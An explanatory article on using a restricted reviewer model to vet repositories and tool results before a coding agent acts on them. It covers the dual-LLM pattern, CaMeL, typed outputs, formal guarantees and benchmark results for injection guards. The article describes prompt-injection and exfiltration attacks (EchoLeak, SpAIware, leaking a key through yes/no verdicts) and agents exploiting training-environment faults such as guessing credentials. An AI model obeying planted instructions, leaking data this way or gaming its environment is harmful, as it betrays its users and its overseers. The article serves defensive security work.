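# Using one AI to vet the environment before another AI acts in it

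## What it means to vet an environment before an agent acts

Environment vetting is a safety measure for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Before an agent reads a document, installs a package or opens a code repository, a second AI model, called the reviewer, inspects the material, and its verdict determines what the agent may see or use. The agent that does the user's task is called the acting agent, and its environment is everything it will read, load or run. The reviewer has fewer powers than the acting agent, and may be able only to read files and return an answer.

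Developers build reviewers because much of what an agent works with comes from people the user has never met. Some of that material is hostile or merely broken, and an agent that acts on it can do real damage if it has access to a shell or a mailbox.

### The agent loop

*I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025) gives a definition that security researchers have since adopted: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A large language model (LLM) only continues a text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, does everything else, including loading files, running the model's tool calls and enforcing permissions.

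Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in an open-source library for parsing dates. The developer has never used the repository. It contains a contributor guide, a setup script that installs the library's dependencies, and a tool configuration file that lists extra tools for the agent, with a description of each and the command that starts it.

The harness sends the model the developer's request and a list of available tools. The model outputs a tool call, which is a short piece of text in a fixed format, in this case asking to read the contributor guide. The harness extracts the call, executes it and adds the result to the conversation, as Willison explains in *How coding agents work*. The model remembers nothing from one output to the next, so the harness sends it the whole conversation again, including the guide. The next output might be a command to run the setup script.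 In all eight production coding agents that *ParseGap* (2026) examines, approved commands go to an ordinary system shell and can do whatever that shell allows. The loop runs until the model signals that it has finished or the loop reaches a step limit.

Outside text can reach an agent before its first tool call. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) presents the loop as an algorithm for agents that people run on their own machines and extend with third-party add-ons. At the start of each task, the harness assembles a prompt from stored memories, tool descriptions and descriptions of installed skill packages (bundles of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do). A stranger may have written any of these. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested put trusted and untrusted text into the same context, the single body of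 text that the model receives.

A harness can enforce some limits regardless of what the model produces. The research prototype in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) works on a temporary copy of the project, rejects file paths outside that copy, offers a fixed set of tools and runs tests with one fixed command. These limits are useful, but the fixed command still runs whatever test files the repository contains, and the path checks cover the agent's file tools but not the programs that the tests start.

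### Instructions and data in one stream

A prompt injection is text that someone places in material an agent reads to make the agent follow someone other than its user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the example of an email with a hidden request to forward a month of internal messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the email and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as though the user had asked. In the date-library repository, the equivalent is an instruction in the contributor guide for AI agents to send the developer's passwords somewhere.

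The weakness starts with how developers build prompts. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes a bug-fixing agent much like this one, in which the model receives the developer's instruction followed by an outside bug report as a single string. In older software, an attacker could similarly type a database command into a web form, and the database would execute it. Programmers fixed that with parameterised queries, which set the structure of the command before inserting the visitor's input, so the database never parses the input as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this fix does not carry over because a database language has a grammar that separates code from data, and natural language has none. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December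 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C agrees and suspects that nobody will ever fully remove the problem, because a language model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn this into a theorem. Part of their proof concerns how well anyone could tell, from a model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether it came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted pieces are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is

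error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sets of representations have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, even the best possible detector errs on one piece in a hundred. For single words the overlap is certain, since a model gives "write" the same starting representation whoever wrote it. For later layers, where the model has mixed each word with its context, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and do not derive it. Another part of the proof is that no finite amount of training can certify the same behaviour over endless ways of encoding the same content. The theorem rules out a guarantee, then, and leaves room for error rates that are very low.

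Experiments support the assumption. Harnesses wrap each piece of text in a role tag that marks it as the user's words, a tool's output and so on. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers on models' internal activations, using identical web text inside different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. They then tested text whose style didn't match its tag. In one model, user-style text inside tool-output tags scored 87.6% user and 9.3% tool output. This confusion also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

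### The two stages

No model reliably ignores hostile text, but a designer can choose which model meets the text first. David C passes on a simple rule, that a model processing material from some party should hold only that party's privileges. The bug-fixing agent cannot keep to this rule, because it needs a shell to do its work and has to read a guide written by strangers. A reviewer can. The procedure runs as follows:

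1. The harness downloads the repository as inert files and runs nothing in it.
2. The reviewer inspects the files. Its input is the material, a description of what to look for and often the user's task, since a command that is normal in one task may be out of place in another.
3. The reviewer returns a verdict: a yes or no, a risk score, or a list of suspect passages.
4. The harness applies the verdict. It admits the material, strips out the suspect parts, labels them as untrusted or refuses the lot.
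5. The acting agent starts work on what remains.

Step 1 has gone wrong in practice. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes two flaws, both since patched, in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. One let code from an untrusted project run before the user had accepted the start-up trust dialog. The other let a malicious repository extract data, including keys to Anthropic's paid service, while the project was still loading. A reviewer that started after the harness had opened the repository would have been too late to prevent either.

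Step 2 depends on the reviewer seeing everything an attacker could have changed. *ParseGap*'s threat model provides a good list for a repository: the text the agent reads, the files, symbolic links (entries that point to other files), Git's own records and local scripts. It treats the machine's settings and system programs outside the repository as trusted. A reviewer that opened only the guide and the source code would miss much of that list.

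The choices in step 4 have different drawbacks. Refusal is the safest, but it may leave the developer without a bug fix. Stripping lets the task continue, but it works only if the reviewer finds every hostile passage and removes nothing the agent needs. Labelling is the weakest, for the reason Ye and colleagues measured. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates delimiters, role labels and written warnings as good engineering practice, but not as a hard security boundary.

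Pant and colleagues exempt from their theorem any system in which a mechanism outside the model decides which tools may run. A reviewer doesn't normally qualify, because it is usually a language model too and reads the same text. Its mistakes do less direct harm, however, since a misled reviewer returns a wrong answer, while a misled acting agent runs a command. The dual-LLM pattern relies on this difference by keeping tools away from the model that reads untrusted text. But if a reviewer wrongly approves hostile text, the acting agent then reads that text with all its powers intact. Vetting makes an attack less likely to reach the agent but doesn't reduce the damage from one that does, which is why David C wants designers to put their effort into fixed, non-AI limits on what the system can do rather than only into keeping bad content away from the model.

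### Three kinds of defect

A reviewer of the date library might be looking for any of three things, and they have little in common.

Hostile instructions are text aimed at the agent, such as the planted sentence in the contributor guide, and they work only if the agent goes along with them. In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) also include text that tilts a decision without giving a command, such as a statement in a paper under review that the paper is the best in its field. Their test is that adding irrelevant text to the material should not change the agent's decision. A guide that called an obscure package "the community standard" could cause the agent to fail that test, even if the guide contained no commands.

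Hostile or sabotaged code does its harm when it runs, and the agent runs code as a normal part of its job. If a setup script copies the developer's keys to a remote server, the agent's resistance to injected instructions does not prevent the theft. Willison (2026) adopted the phrase "confused environment" for an attack in which hostile files did the damage and the agent obeyed no planted instruction. The harmful code may not be in the repository. Udinmwen (2026), in *Agentic AI tools now need real safeguards against this kind of indirection*, reported that researchers used a repository containing no hostile code to get Claude Code to run hostile code while it was trying to fix an error. So a reviewer has to consider what a setup script will fetch as well as what it contains.

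Some faults in an environment are accidental. The library's tests might pass whatever the code returns, or the sandbox might have an open network connection through which the agent can download the finished fix. *AuraForge* (2026), on training coding agents, describes a common way such faults arise. Engineers build the task's disk image with the repository in its repaired state, so that everything installs properly, and then roll back only the working files. A copy of the repaired code can survive elsewhere in the image, and an agent that finds it can submit it without solving the task. During training, such faults can also teach an agent to exploit them. Anthropic reports that some of its computer-use environments had accidentally rewarded guessing login credentials, and that related exploits then appeared in environments the model had not trained on.

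A reviewer needs different evidence to find each kind of defect. To find a hostile instruction, it looks for language that tries to steer a machine. Sabotaged code contains no such language, so the reviewer has to work out what the program would do, and a call that steals keys may look like any other network call. A broken test suite can contain no malicious code at all, so the reviewer has to compare what the tests reward with what the developer wants. Qu and colleagues concluded that PromptArmor, a defence that prompts an off-the-shelf model to find and remove injected instructions, offers partial protection against several effects of hostile text but none against a malicious tool, because it never checks whether a tool matches its description. They analysed designs rather than testing reviewers, and a strong general-purpose model may well be good at all three jobs. But a high score on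 finding planted instructions is no evidence of that, so a developer would have to test each job separately.

### Neighbouring checks

Vetting checks the agent's inputs. Two other practices also use one model to check another's work, and published results do not always distinguish between the three.

In an action check, a model judges a proposed action just before it runs. Trusted monitoring, in which a weaker but more trusted model watches a stronger one that may have bad aims, often works this way. Anthropic uses both vetting and action checks in Claude Code's auto mode. Detectors called probes inspect each tool result before the model acts on it, so vetting can happen at every turn of the agent's loop as well as once at the start. A separate classifier blocks dangerous tool calls before they run. Anthropic reasons that an attack would have to defeat both layers independently, which is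 right to the extent that the two fail on different cases.

Review of finished work comes last. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), a fresh agent with a clean context audits a completed C program for security defects and recommends repairs where it can. *AuraForge* also searched completed runs for leaked answers. A rule-based scan flagged about a quarter of the runs, and a language model with read-only tools then judged whether the agent had obtained the repaired code. In the date library example, a reviewer of finished work would read the patch, which could be flawless even if the setup script had taken the developer's keys an hour earlier.

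### Measuring a reviewer

Suppose a reviewer inspects 1,000 repositories, of which 20 are harmful. The counts here are invented.

| | Reviewer flags | Reviewer passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The false-negative rate is the share of harmful items that the reviewer passes, here 2 in 20, or 10%. Recall is one minus that rate, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the reviewer flags, 49 in 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, 18 in 67, or about 27%. Both error rates are low, but nearly three in four flags are false because harmless repositories are so much more common than harmful ones.

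Many reviewers return a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which an item is flagged. A lower threshold catches more harmful items but raises more false alarms. AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The table contains 20 × 980 = 19,600 pairs of one harmful and one harmless item, and a reviewer that ordered 18,620 of them correctly would have an AUROC of 0.95.

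*What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.956 for a detector that traces an agent's tool calls back to the text that prompted them, with 93.4% recall at a false-positive rate of 6.7%. A published precision figure means little without the share of harmful items in the test set. At this detector's rates, precision would be 93% if half the items were harmful, but 22% if 20 in 1,000 were.

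Error rates also depend on the attacker. Anthropic reports that on a fixed set of known attacks, single attempts against Fable 5.1 without its probes succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. An automated attacker trained on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test succeeded in 56.87% of attempts without the probes and 12.80% with them. With 200 attempts at each scenario, it succeeded at least once in 38 of the 40 without the probes and 36 with them. Anthropic considers this test more favorable to the attacker than real conditions, and every success without the probes came after another safety filter had handed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

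## Restricting what the reviewer can do and say

A reviewer reads the same hostile text as the acting agent and, being a language model, may obey it. If the date library's contributor guide contains an instruction to send the developer's passwords to a stranger, a reviewer with the passwords and a network connection could carry it out before the acting agent has started. Security engineers would call such a reviewer a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone with fewer rights tricks into misusing its own. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner for agent tools, developed at Tencent, that treats everything it audits as untrusted for this reason.

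Designers usually plan for the worst case. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a commentary on a paper of the same name, argues that designers should assume anyone who gets text into a model's input has complete control over its output and tool calls. Current models resist most known attacks, so this assumption overstates the danger, but it lets a developer work out the worst outcome from the reviewer's permissions without guessing how often an attack will work.

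### Powers to remove

The simplest reviewer has no tools. The harness puts the material into its prompt and collects an answer. But a whole repository rarely fits into one prompt, and a code reviewer with more access may find more, so a developer may let it list, search and read files. Write access is riskier, even inside the repository. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) analyses a 2025 flaw in the agent mode of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The agent asked the user to confirm terminal commands but wrote workspace files without asking, including one with a setting that turned off every confirmation. A reviewer that could write to the date library could likewise change the configuration the acting agent is about to load.

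The reviewer should be able to read only the target it is vetting. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) models a reported attack in which a user asked an agent to look at the open issues of a public GitHub repository. One issue contained an instruction to collect information about the author. Because the agent also had access to the user's private repositories, it was able to publish private data from them in a pull request. For the date library, the harness should refuse any path outside the downloaded folder. It should resolve symbolic links before checking the path, since a link inside the folder can point to the developer's key file.

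A reviewer cannot leak a secret it never receives, whatever instructions it follows. The harness should therefore start the reviewer without the developer's keys, mailbox or saved conversations. The reviewer usually does receive the user's task, so a developer with a confidential task may want to give it a shortened description.

Removing the network is harder than it looks, because even a request that only reads can carry information out. In one of Dongol's examples, an injected program fetches one of two web pages depending on a secret, and whoever runs the server learns the secret from which page was fetched. A reviewer with no network tool can still leak information through its answer if other software acts on it. In the EchoLeak attack, an email caused Microsoft 365 Copilot to put the user's data into the address of an image in its reply, and the user's software sent the data out when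 it fetched the image. A report for a human reader should therefore contain no live links or images.

The reviewer needs a fresh context for each item. If one session reviews a hundred packages in a row, hostile text in the third can influence the verdicts on the remaining ninety-seven. Clearing the visible conversation is not always enough. In an attack named SpAIware, which Dongol also models, a web page caused ChatGPT to store an instruction in its long-term memory, and ChatGPT then loaded that memory into every later conversation. A reviewer should have no long-term memory, or the harness should treat the memory's contents as untrusted text.

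Ordinary software has to enforce all of these restrictions, because hostile material can override an instruction in the reviewer's prompt, such as one not to use the network. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that AISVS, a security standard from the nonprofit OWASP, requires application logic or a policy engine, rather than the model, to make access decisions for an agent's actions.

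### The dual-LLM pattern

With these powers gone, the reviewer's answer is the only route left from the hostile text to the acting agent. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a way to close it. A privileged model takes the user's requests and has the tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has none, and the designer expects it "to have the potential to go rogue at any moment". Between them sits the controller, which is ordinary software. Willison's example is a request to summarise the latest email:

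1. The controller passes the user's request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model outputs a call to fetch the email and store it under the name $VAR1.
3. The controller fetches the email and keeps the text to itself. The privileged model sees only the name.
4. The privileged model outputs a request for the quarantined model to summarise $VAR1.
5. The controller inserts the real text into the quarantined model's prompt, stores the resulting summary as $VAR2 and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
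6. The privileged model outputs a message to the user that contains the name $VAR2, and the controller fills in the summary on the user's screen.

An instruction in the email can corrupt the summary, but it cannot reach the model that has the tools. Willison lets the controller pass the quarantined model's output to that model only when the quarantined model is sorting text into a fixed set of categories and the controller has checked that the output is exactly one of them. A reviewer's yes or no meets this condition.

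The user still reads the summary, and a hostile summary could persuade them to copy private data to a website. Willison also called the whole solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because one programming mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model would undo the protection.

### What CaMeL changed

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind found a gap in the pattern and built a system called CaMeL (for "capabilities for machine learning") to close it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, accepts the criticism and explains it with their example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in a file of meeting notes. The privileged model plans correctly and never sees the notes, but the quarantined model extracts the address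 from them, and an instruction in the notes can make it return the attacker's address. The assistant then follows the plan but sends the document to the attacker.

In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python before anything reads the untrusted data. A special interpreter runs the program and records which values came from which others, so an address that a model extracted from untrusted notes is also treated as untrusted. Each value has tags, called capabilities, that record its source and who may read it, and a policy checks those tags before each tool call. An email policy might allow messages to known addresses and require the user's approval for any others.

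The interpreter catches the wrong recipient without having to recognise the attack, which is why Willison prefers CaMeL to defences that add another model. He considers a detector that catches 99% of injections a failure, because attackers will search for the remaining 1%. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and that users who see too many approval requests start approving everything.

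### Answers that cannot hold an instruction

Variables work when the privileged model doesn't need information about the text's contents. An agent fixing a bug needs that information, as does a harness deciding whether to open a repository. In these cases the quarantined side has to return some information, and the form of that information is what matters.

Suppose the date library's reviewer writes a paragraph about the contributor guide, and the harness gives that paragraph to the acting agent. If an injection in the guide misleads the reviewer, the paragraph may recommend running an extra command before starting work. The acting agent then receives the attacker's instruction in a security report from its own harness, which may make it more convincing than it was in the guide. The injection also reaches the acting agent if the reviewer correctly flags the passage but quotes it as evidence.

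With a yes/no verdict, the harness accepts two strings and treats anything else as a refusal. Neither string can name a command or an address. The harness also has to discard all malformed output, because an error message that repeats it would reintroduce free text. A developer who wants the reasons can still have the reviewer write a report, as long as the harness never shows it to the acting agent.

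The map-reduce pattern, one of six in the 2025 paper that Willison discusses, applies this to many items. For example, an agent might need to find this month's invoices in a set of files and send them to the accounting department. A separate sub-agent reads each file and returns only true or false, and ordinary software gathers the files marked true. A hostile file can affect whether it is included, but not whether other files are. A reviewer of the date library could work the same way, using a fresh session for each file.

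*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* extends the idea to richer answers. The quarantined agent may return whole numbers, decimal numbers, true/false values and choices from a list that the developer has vetted. It may combine several of these into a record, called a handoff, with a cap on the length of any list. Text can pass without restriction to the quarantined agent, which does not control actions.

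In its bug-fixing design, the quarantined agent reads the bug report and returns a bug category, an estimate of the fix's size and a list of suspicious code regions, each with a file number, a start line, an end line and a role. A planner that has never seen the report uses this to write three possible plans in plain English. A judge model that has seen the report picks the best plan and returns only its number. A vetting reviewer could likewise report suspect passages as file and line numbers, and the harness could cut those lines before the acting agent reads the files.

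### How much an answer can carry

If the reviewer has to choose one of n options, hostile text can affect only which option arrives. Information theory measures the uncertainty in such a choice by its entropy H, which is largest when all n options are equally likely. If option i has probability pᵢ, then

information in one answer ≤ H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ ≤ log₂(n)

A yes/no verdict carries at most one bit, and a whole-number score from 0 to 10 carries at most log₂(11), or about 3.5 bits. If the reviewer gives k answers, each with n options, the limit is k × log₂(n) bits. These limits assume that the recipient gets nothing else from the reviewer. If the recipient can tell a failed review from a "no", a yes/no verdict has three possible outcomes and its limit rises to about 1.6 bits.

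A reviewer limited to yes/no answers can still leak a secret over many answers, which is another reason to keep secrets from it. If a misled reviewer knew a 128-bit key, and an attacker could submit files and see each verdict, 128 answers would be enough to reveal the whole key.

The safety of passing on an answer depends on what a model can read in it, not just on how many bits it carries. The 2025 design-patterns paper suggests that a quarantined model could turn untrusted documentation into a strict description of a programming interface, with method names of at most 30 characters. Willison doubts that this is safe, since an attacker might fit a harmful suggestion into a method name. A 30-character name made of letters, digits and underscores can carry about 179 bits. A bug-fixing handoff with five code regions, in a repository of 1,024 files of 1,024 lines each, can carry about 172. But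 a model can read a method name as a suggestion, while a line number only points to a place in a file. Line numbers lose this advantage if they have no upper limit, because anyone can encode text as one long number, and an agent might decode it.

### When the typed answer is wrong

Typed output restricts what the reviewer can return, but the reviewer can still return "safe" for a hostile repository. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* explicitly excludes from its guarantee attacks that mislead the quarantined agent into returning irrelevant or false values. For example, CaMeL requires the quarantined model to return Bob's address in the format of an email address, but the attacker's address also fits that format.

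A single wrong yes/no answer can matter a great deal. Dongol replayed recorded answers from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players protect accounts with a prompt that contains a secret access code. A model decides whether a visitor has given the code. One 18-character input that contained none of the codes got into 43 accounts. These cases were selected, so they don't show how often such an attack works, but they show that a model can wrongly answer a yes/no question that one line of ordinary code would always get right. Dongol's remedy is to have code compare the visitor's input with the access code.

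Ordinary software can do parts of a reviewer's job, such as checking whether a file is a symbolic link or whether a package matches its published checksum, and hostile text has no influence on the result. Deciding whether a setup script does something its users would object to still takes judgement, which the inspected material can sway in several ways.

A designer can also limit the effect of each wrong answer. The type-directed paper's shopping agent has to use product reviews that strangers wrote. Its quarantined model gives each review a score from 0 to 10 for how strongly it supports the product and another for relevance, and the agent uses only the medians and the number of reviews. One hostile review can then shift the result only slightly, though an attacker who wrote most of the reviews could still control it. A vetting verdict on a whole repository lacks this protection, because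 a single mistaken "safe" lets in everything the repository contains.

### The cost in usefulness

The type-directed paper built two versions of each of three agents, one ordinary and one with typed separation, and measured how often each version completed its task and how often an attack succeeded.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, separated | Attacks succeeding, ordinary | Attacks succeeding, separated |
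|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, and the experiment, which used one fixed attack text for each agent, mainly confirms that the implementation had no leak. The completion rates are more informative. Separation did not measurably reduce completion where the useful content was a score or a time slot. It reduced the number of bugs fixed by a third, a loss of 42 fixes across the 180 bugs in the test, because a bug report explains the problem in words that no list of categories captures. Developing the format also took considerable trial and error on a separate set of bugs, and every design needs at least two agents.

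Even this result would not carry over to the date library, because the experiment treated only the bug report as hostile. The planner and the final agent read the repository directly, so an instruction in its contributor guide would reach both. The harness also replaces each file number with the file's path before passing it on, and in an untrusted repository the attacker may have chosen that path. Full separation would require the acting agent to fix code that it cannot read.

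### What separation guarantees

In November 2026, Dongol, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, published two papers that work out which guarantees such designs give. Both compare a real agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan under the same controls but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent keeps secrets if an attacker can learn nothing through it that they couldn't learn through the reference agent. It has integrity if, given the same trusted inputs, an attacker can cause only sequences of actions that they could also cause in the reference agent.

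The integrity standard rules out new kinds of action but permits a wrong value in an expected one. For an agent that pays invoices, Dongol counts an extra payment to an attacker as a violation, because no invoice would make the reference pay twice. An injection that only changes the payee is not a violation, because an invoice could have named that payee.

Dongol checked small model agents against both standards, with proofs in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. These are some of the results:

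| Design of the model agent | Keeps secrets | Has integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Marks untrusted text and asks the model not to obey it | No | No |
| Dual LLM without tags | No | Yes |
| Dual LLM with tags on private data | Yes | Yes |
| Removes every tool an injection could call at the first untrusted read | Yes | Yes |

The untagged dual-LLM agent fails to protect secrets because its quarantined model receives both the user's private notes and the attacker's email when it drafts a reply. The model can quote the notes in the reply, which the plan then sends. With tags, the monitor (the software that allows or denies each tool call) refuses to send anything that a model computed from private data. This blocks the leak, but it also blocks legitimate replies. Tags can still miss a leak when private data affects which message the plan sends. For example, if the plan sends a 1 or a 0 depending on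 the quarantined model's answer, both messages look public, but the attacker learns something about the notes. CaMeL's strict mode tags such decisions too.

The last design in the table has the most general proof. The proof covers every plan and every choice of which text the model obeys, as long as each injection amounts to a single tool call and nothing restores the tools afterwards. The design would not suit the date library, because the acting agent needs its shell after reading the guide. Neither standard measures this loss of usefulness. As Dongol notes, a monitor that denies every call passes trivially, so a developer has to test usefulness separately.

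Dongol lists seven assumptions that a real system has to meet:

- Trusted software runs the plan, so the model cannot skip or change a step.
- The model reaches tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor.
- Untrusted text enters the model's context only after the monitor has allowed the read.
- A refused request has no effect that the attacker can see.
- The attacker sees neither the monitor's state nor the agent's internal steps.
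- A fresh session clears everything the model retained from untrusted text.
- The attacker cannot write to the sources that the system trusts, which disqualifies a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders.

Some of these assumptions have failed in real products. In Claude Code, project code ran before the trust dialog that was meant to stop it, and SpAIware violated the assumption about fresh sessions.

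The proofs also require a plan that is complete before anything reads untrusted text. Dongol excludes agents whose model chooses every call as it goes, because there is no fixed plan to compare them with. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) makes a related argument that neither CaMeL nor FIDES (a system that checks trust and confidentiality labels on each tool call) gives a sound guarantee for agents, which in practice are arbitrary programs that generate code.

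A vetting stage can meet the requirement. The harness fixes the steps in advance (download, review, apply the verdict), and the reviewer acts as the quarantined model. Dongol verified dual-LLM agents one plan at a time and did not include this plan, but the same reasoning applies. If the assumptions hold and the reviewer has no secrets, hostile text can change only the verdict. The coding agent that runs afterwards chooses each command based on what it has just read, so no such guarantee applies to the agent once the harness admits the contributor guide.

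## Screening text before the agent reads it

The simplest reviewer reads each document, message or tool result just before it enters the acting agent's context and looks for instructions that do not belong there. Papers usually call this kind of reviewer a guard. The probes in Claude Code are one example. A developer can add a guard without changing the agent.

Some injections never lead to an action, so checking an agent's actions can't replace screening the text it reads. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that judges an agent's tool calls. The paper excludes injections that only change what the agent tells its user. An agent that summarises an email falsely, or repeats a phishing link from it, makes no tool call that the defence could block. A guard can remove such an injection before the agent reads it.

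### How PromptArmor works

Earlier studies had concluded that a general-purpose model could not do this job from a prompt alone. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, tried again with newer models and a more careful prompt. In their example, a user asks a banking agent to make a payment for the most recent transaction, and an attacker has planted an instruction in the transaction history. PromptArmor handles it as follows:

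1. The agent requests the transaction history, and the harness holds back the result.
2. The harness sends the result to the guard and asks whether it contains an injected prompt. The guard can compare the text with the user's task, which helps when an instruction looks innocent on its own.
3. If the guard answers no, the agent receives the result unchanged.
4. If the guard answers yes, it also copies out the injected text.
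5. Ordinary code finds that text in the original and deletes it. The guard's copy often differs from the original in spacing or punctuation, so the code searches for the same words in the same order and allows any characters between them.
6. The agent receives what is left and carries on with the payment.

The code in step 5 only deletes text, so nothing the guard writes can reach the agent. A misled guard can still leave an injection in place or cause the code to delete harmless text. The search must also match every word the guard copied, so if the guard changes a single word, the injection stays in the text even though the guard detected it.

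### The AgentDojo test

Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor on a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built for measuring prompt injection. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and an online bank. Each has a set of user tasks, such as paying a bill, and a set of attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives

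(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 adversarial scenarios

After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts to determine whether the agent completed its task and whether the attacker achieved their goal. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

In the PromptArmor test, GPT-4.1 was the acting agent and the injections used four fixed wordings. In the last column below, an attack counts as successful if any of the four wordings worked. The other columns are averages over the four. A task counts as completed if the agent finished it under attack without also doing what the attacker wanted.

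| Guard | Clean results flagged | Injected results missed | Tasks completed | Attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.27% | 54.53% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 72.02% | 0.00% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4o | 0.07% | 0.23% | 68.68% | 0.47% |
| PromptArmor with o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% | 76.35% | 0.08% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 11.24% | 15.74% | 51.35% | 6.84% |
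| DataSentinel | 0.10% | 48.78% | 46.38% | 38.63% |
| DeBERTa classifier | 28.41% | 22.03% | 29.73% | 18.92% |

With GPT-4.1 as both guard and agent, no attack succeeded. The guard missed about one in 770 injected results and wrongly flagged about one in 180 clean results. Task completion also rose by almost eight percentage points, because an agent that doesn't see the injection can continue with the user's task.

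GPT-3.5 did much worse, partly because it needed a definition of the term "prompt injection." Without one in the prompt, it missed 60.24% of injected results, and 34.50% of attacks succeeded. Adding a definition cut the misses to 15.74% but raised false positives from 0.06% to 11.24%. The agent then completed fewer tasks than with no guard.

A model might do well on a public benchmark because it has memorised the samples. Shi and colleagues checked this by giving GPT-4.1 the first part of each AgentDojo sample and comparing its continuation with the rest. Only 3.5% of the continuations were close enough to suggest memorisation. But the check covers only the benchmark's samples, and a model may have learned common attack wordings elsewhere.

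### Small detectors and the role of size

The DeBERTa classifier in the table is a small language model that the company ProtectAI trained to label text as an injection or not. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether the text hijacks a detection model. The harness gives the model a secret string, tells it to repeat the string and ignore whatever follows, and then adds the untrusted text. If the model does not repeat the string, it has probably obeyed something in the text, so the harness flags the text. The developers trained the detection model to be especially easy to hijack, alternating between finding injections that escaped detection and retraining the model on them.

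In its developers' own tests, DataSentinel missed at most 7% of injections and raised almost no false alarms, but on AgentDojo it missed nearly half. Careless set-up probably doesn't explain the gap, since three of DataSentinel's five developers also worked on PromptArmor. The method may not have carried over from the original tests, which attached injections to the data in single prompts, to AgentDojo, which hides them in the results of an agent's tool calls.

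Shi and colleagues ran PromptArmor with three sizes of Qwen3 model, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 62.57% of clean results without reasoning and missed 75.71% of injected ones with it. Reasoning reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's miss rate from 26.59% to 15.78%. The 32-billion-parameter model made almost no errors in either mode. A guard has to work out whom a sentence addresses and whether it serves the user's task, and the smallest model apparently could not do this even with reasoning.

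Training can partly make up for a detector's small size if the training data resembles what the detector will read. Liu (2026) retested 15 small detectors in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, a study unconnected with DataSentinel. Liu replayed AgentDojo's correct tool calls without any model or attack to ensure that the tool results were clean, then set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of clean results.

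At that setting, a detector called PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code answers, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs. It also included most of the attack texts in another collection, but as short prompts rather than inside tool results. When Liu placed that collection's attacks inside tool results, PIGuard did no better on the ones it had been trained on (52.1% caught) than on the ones it had not (55.8%).

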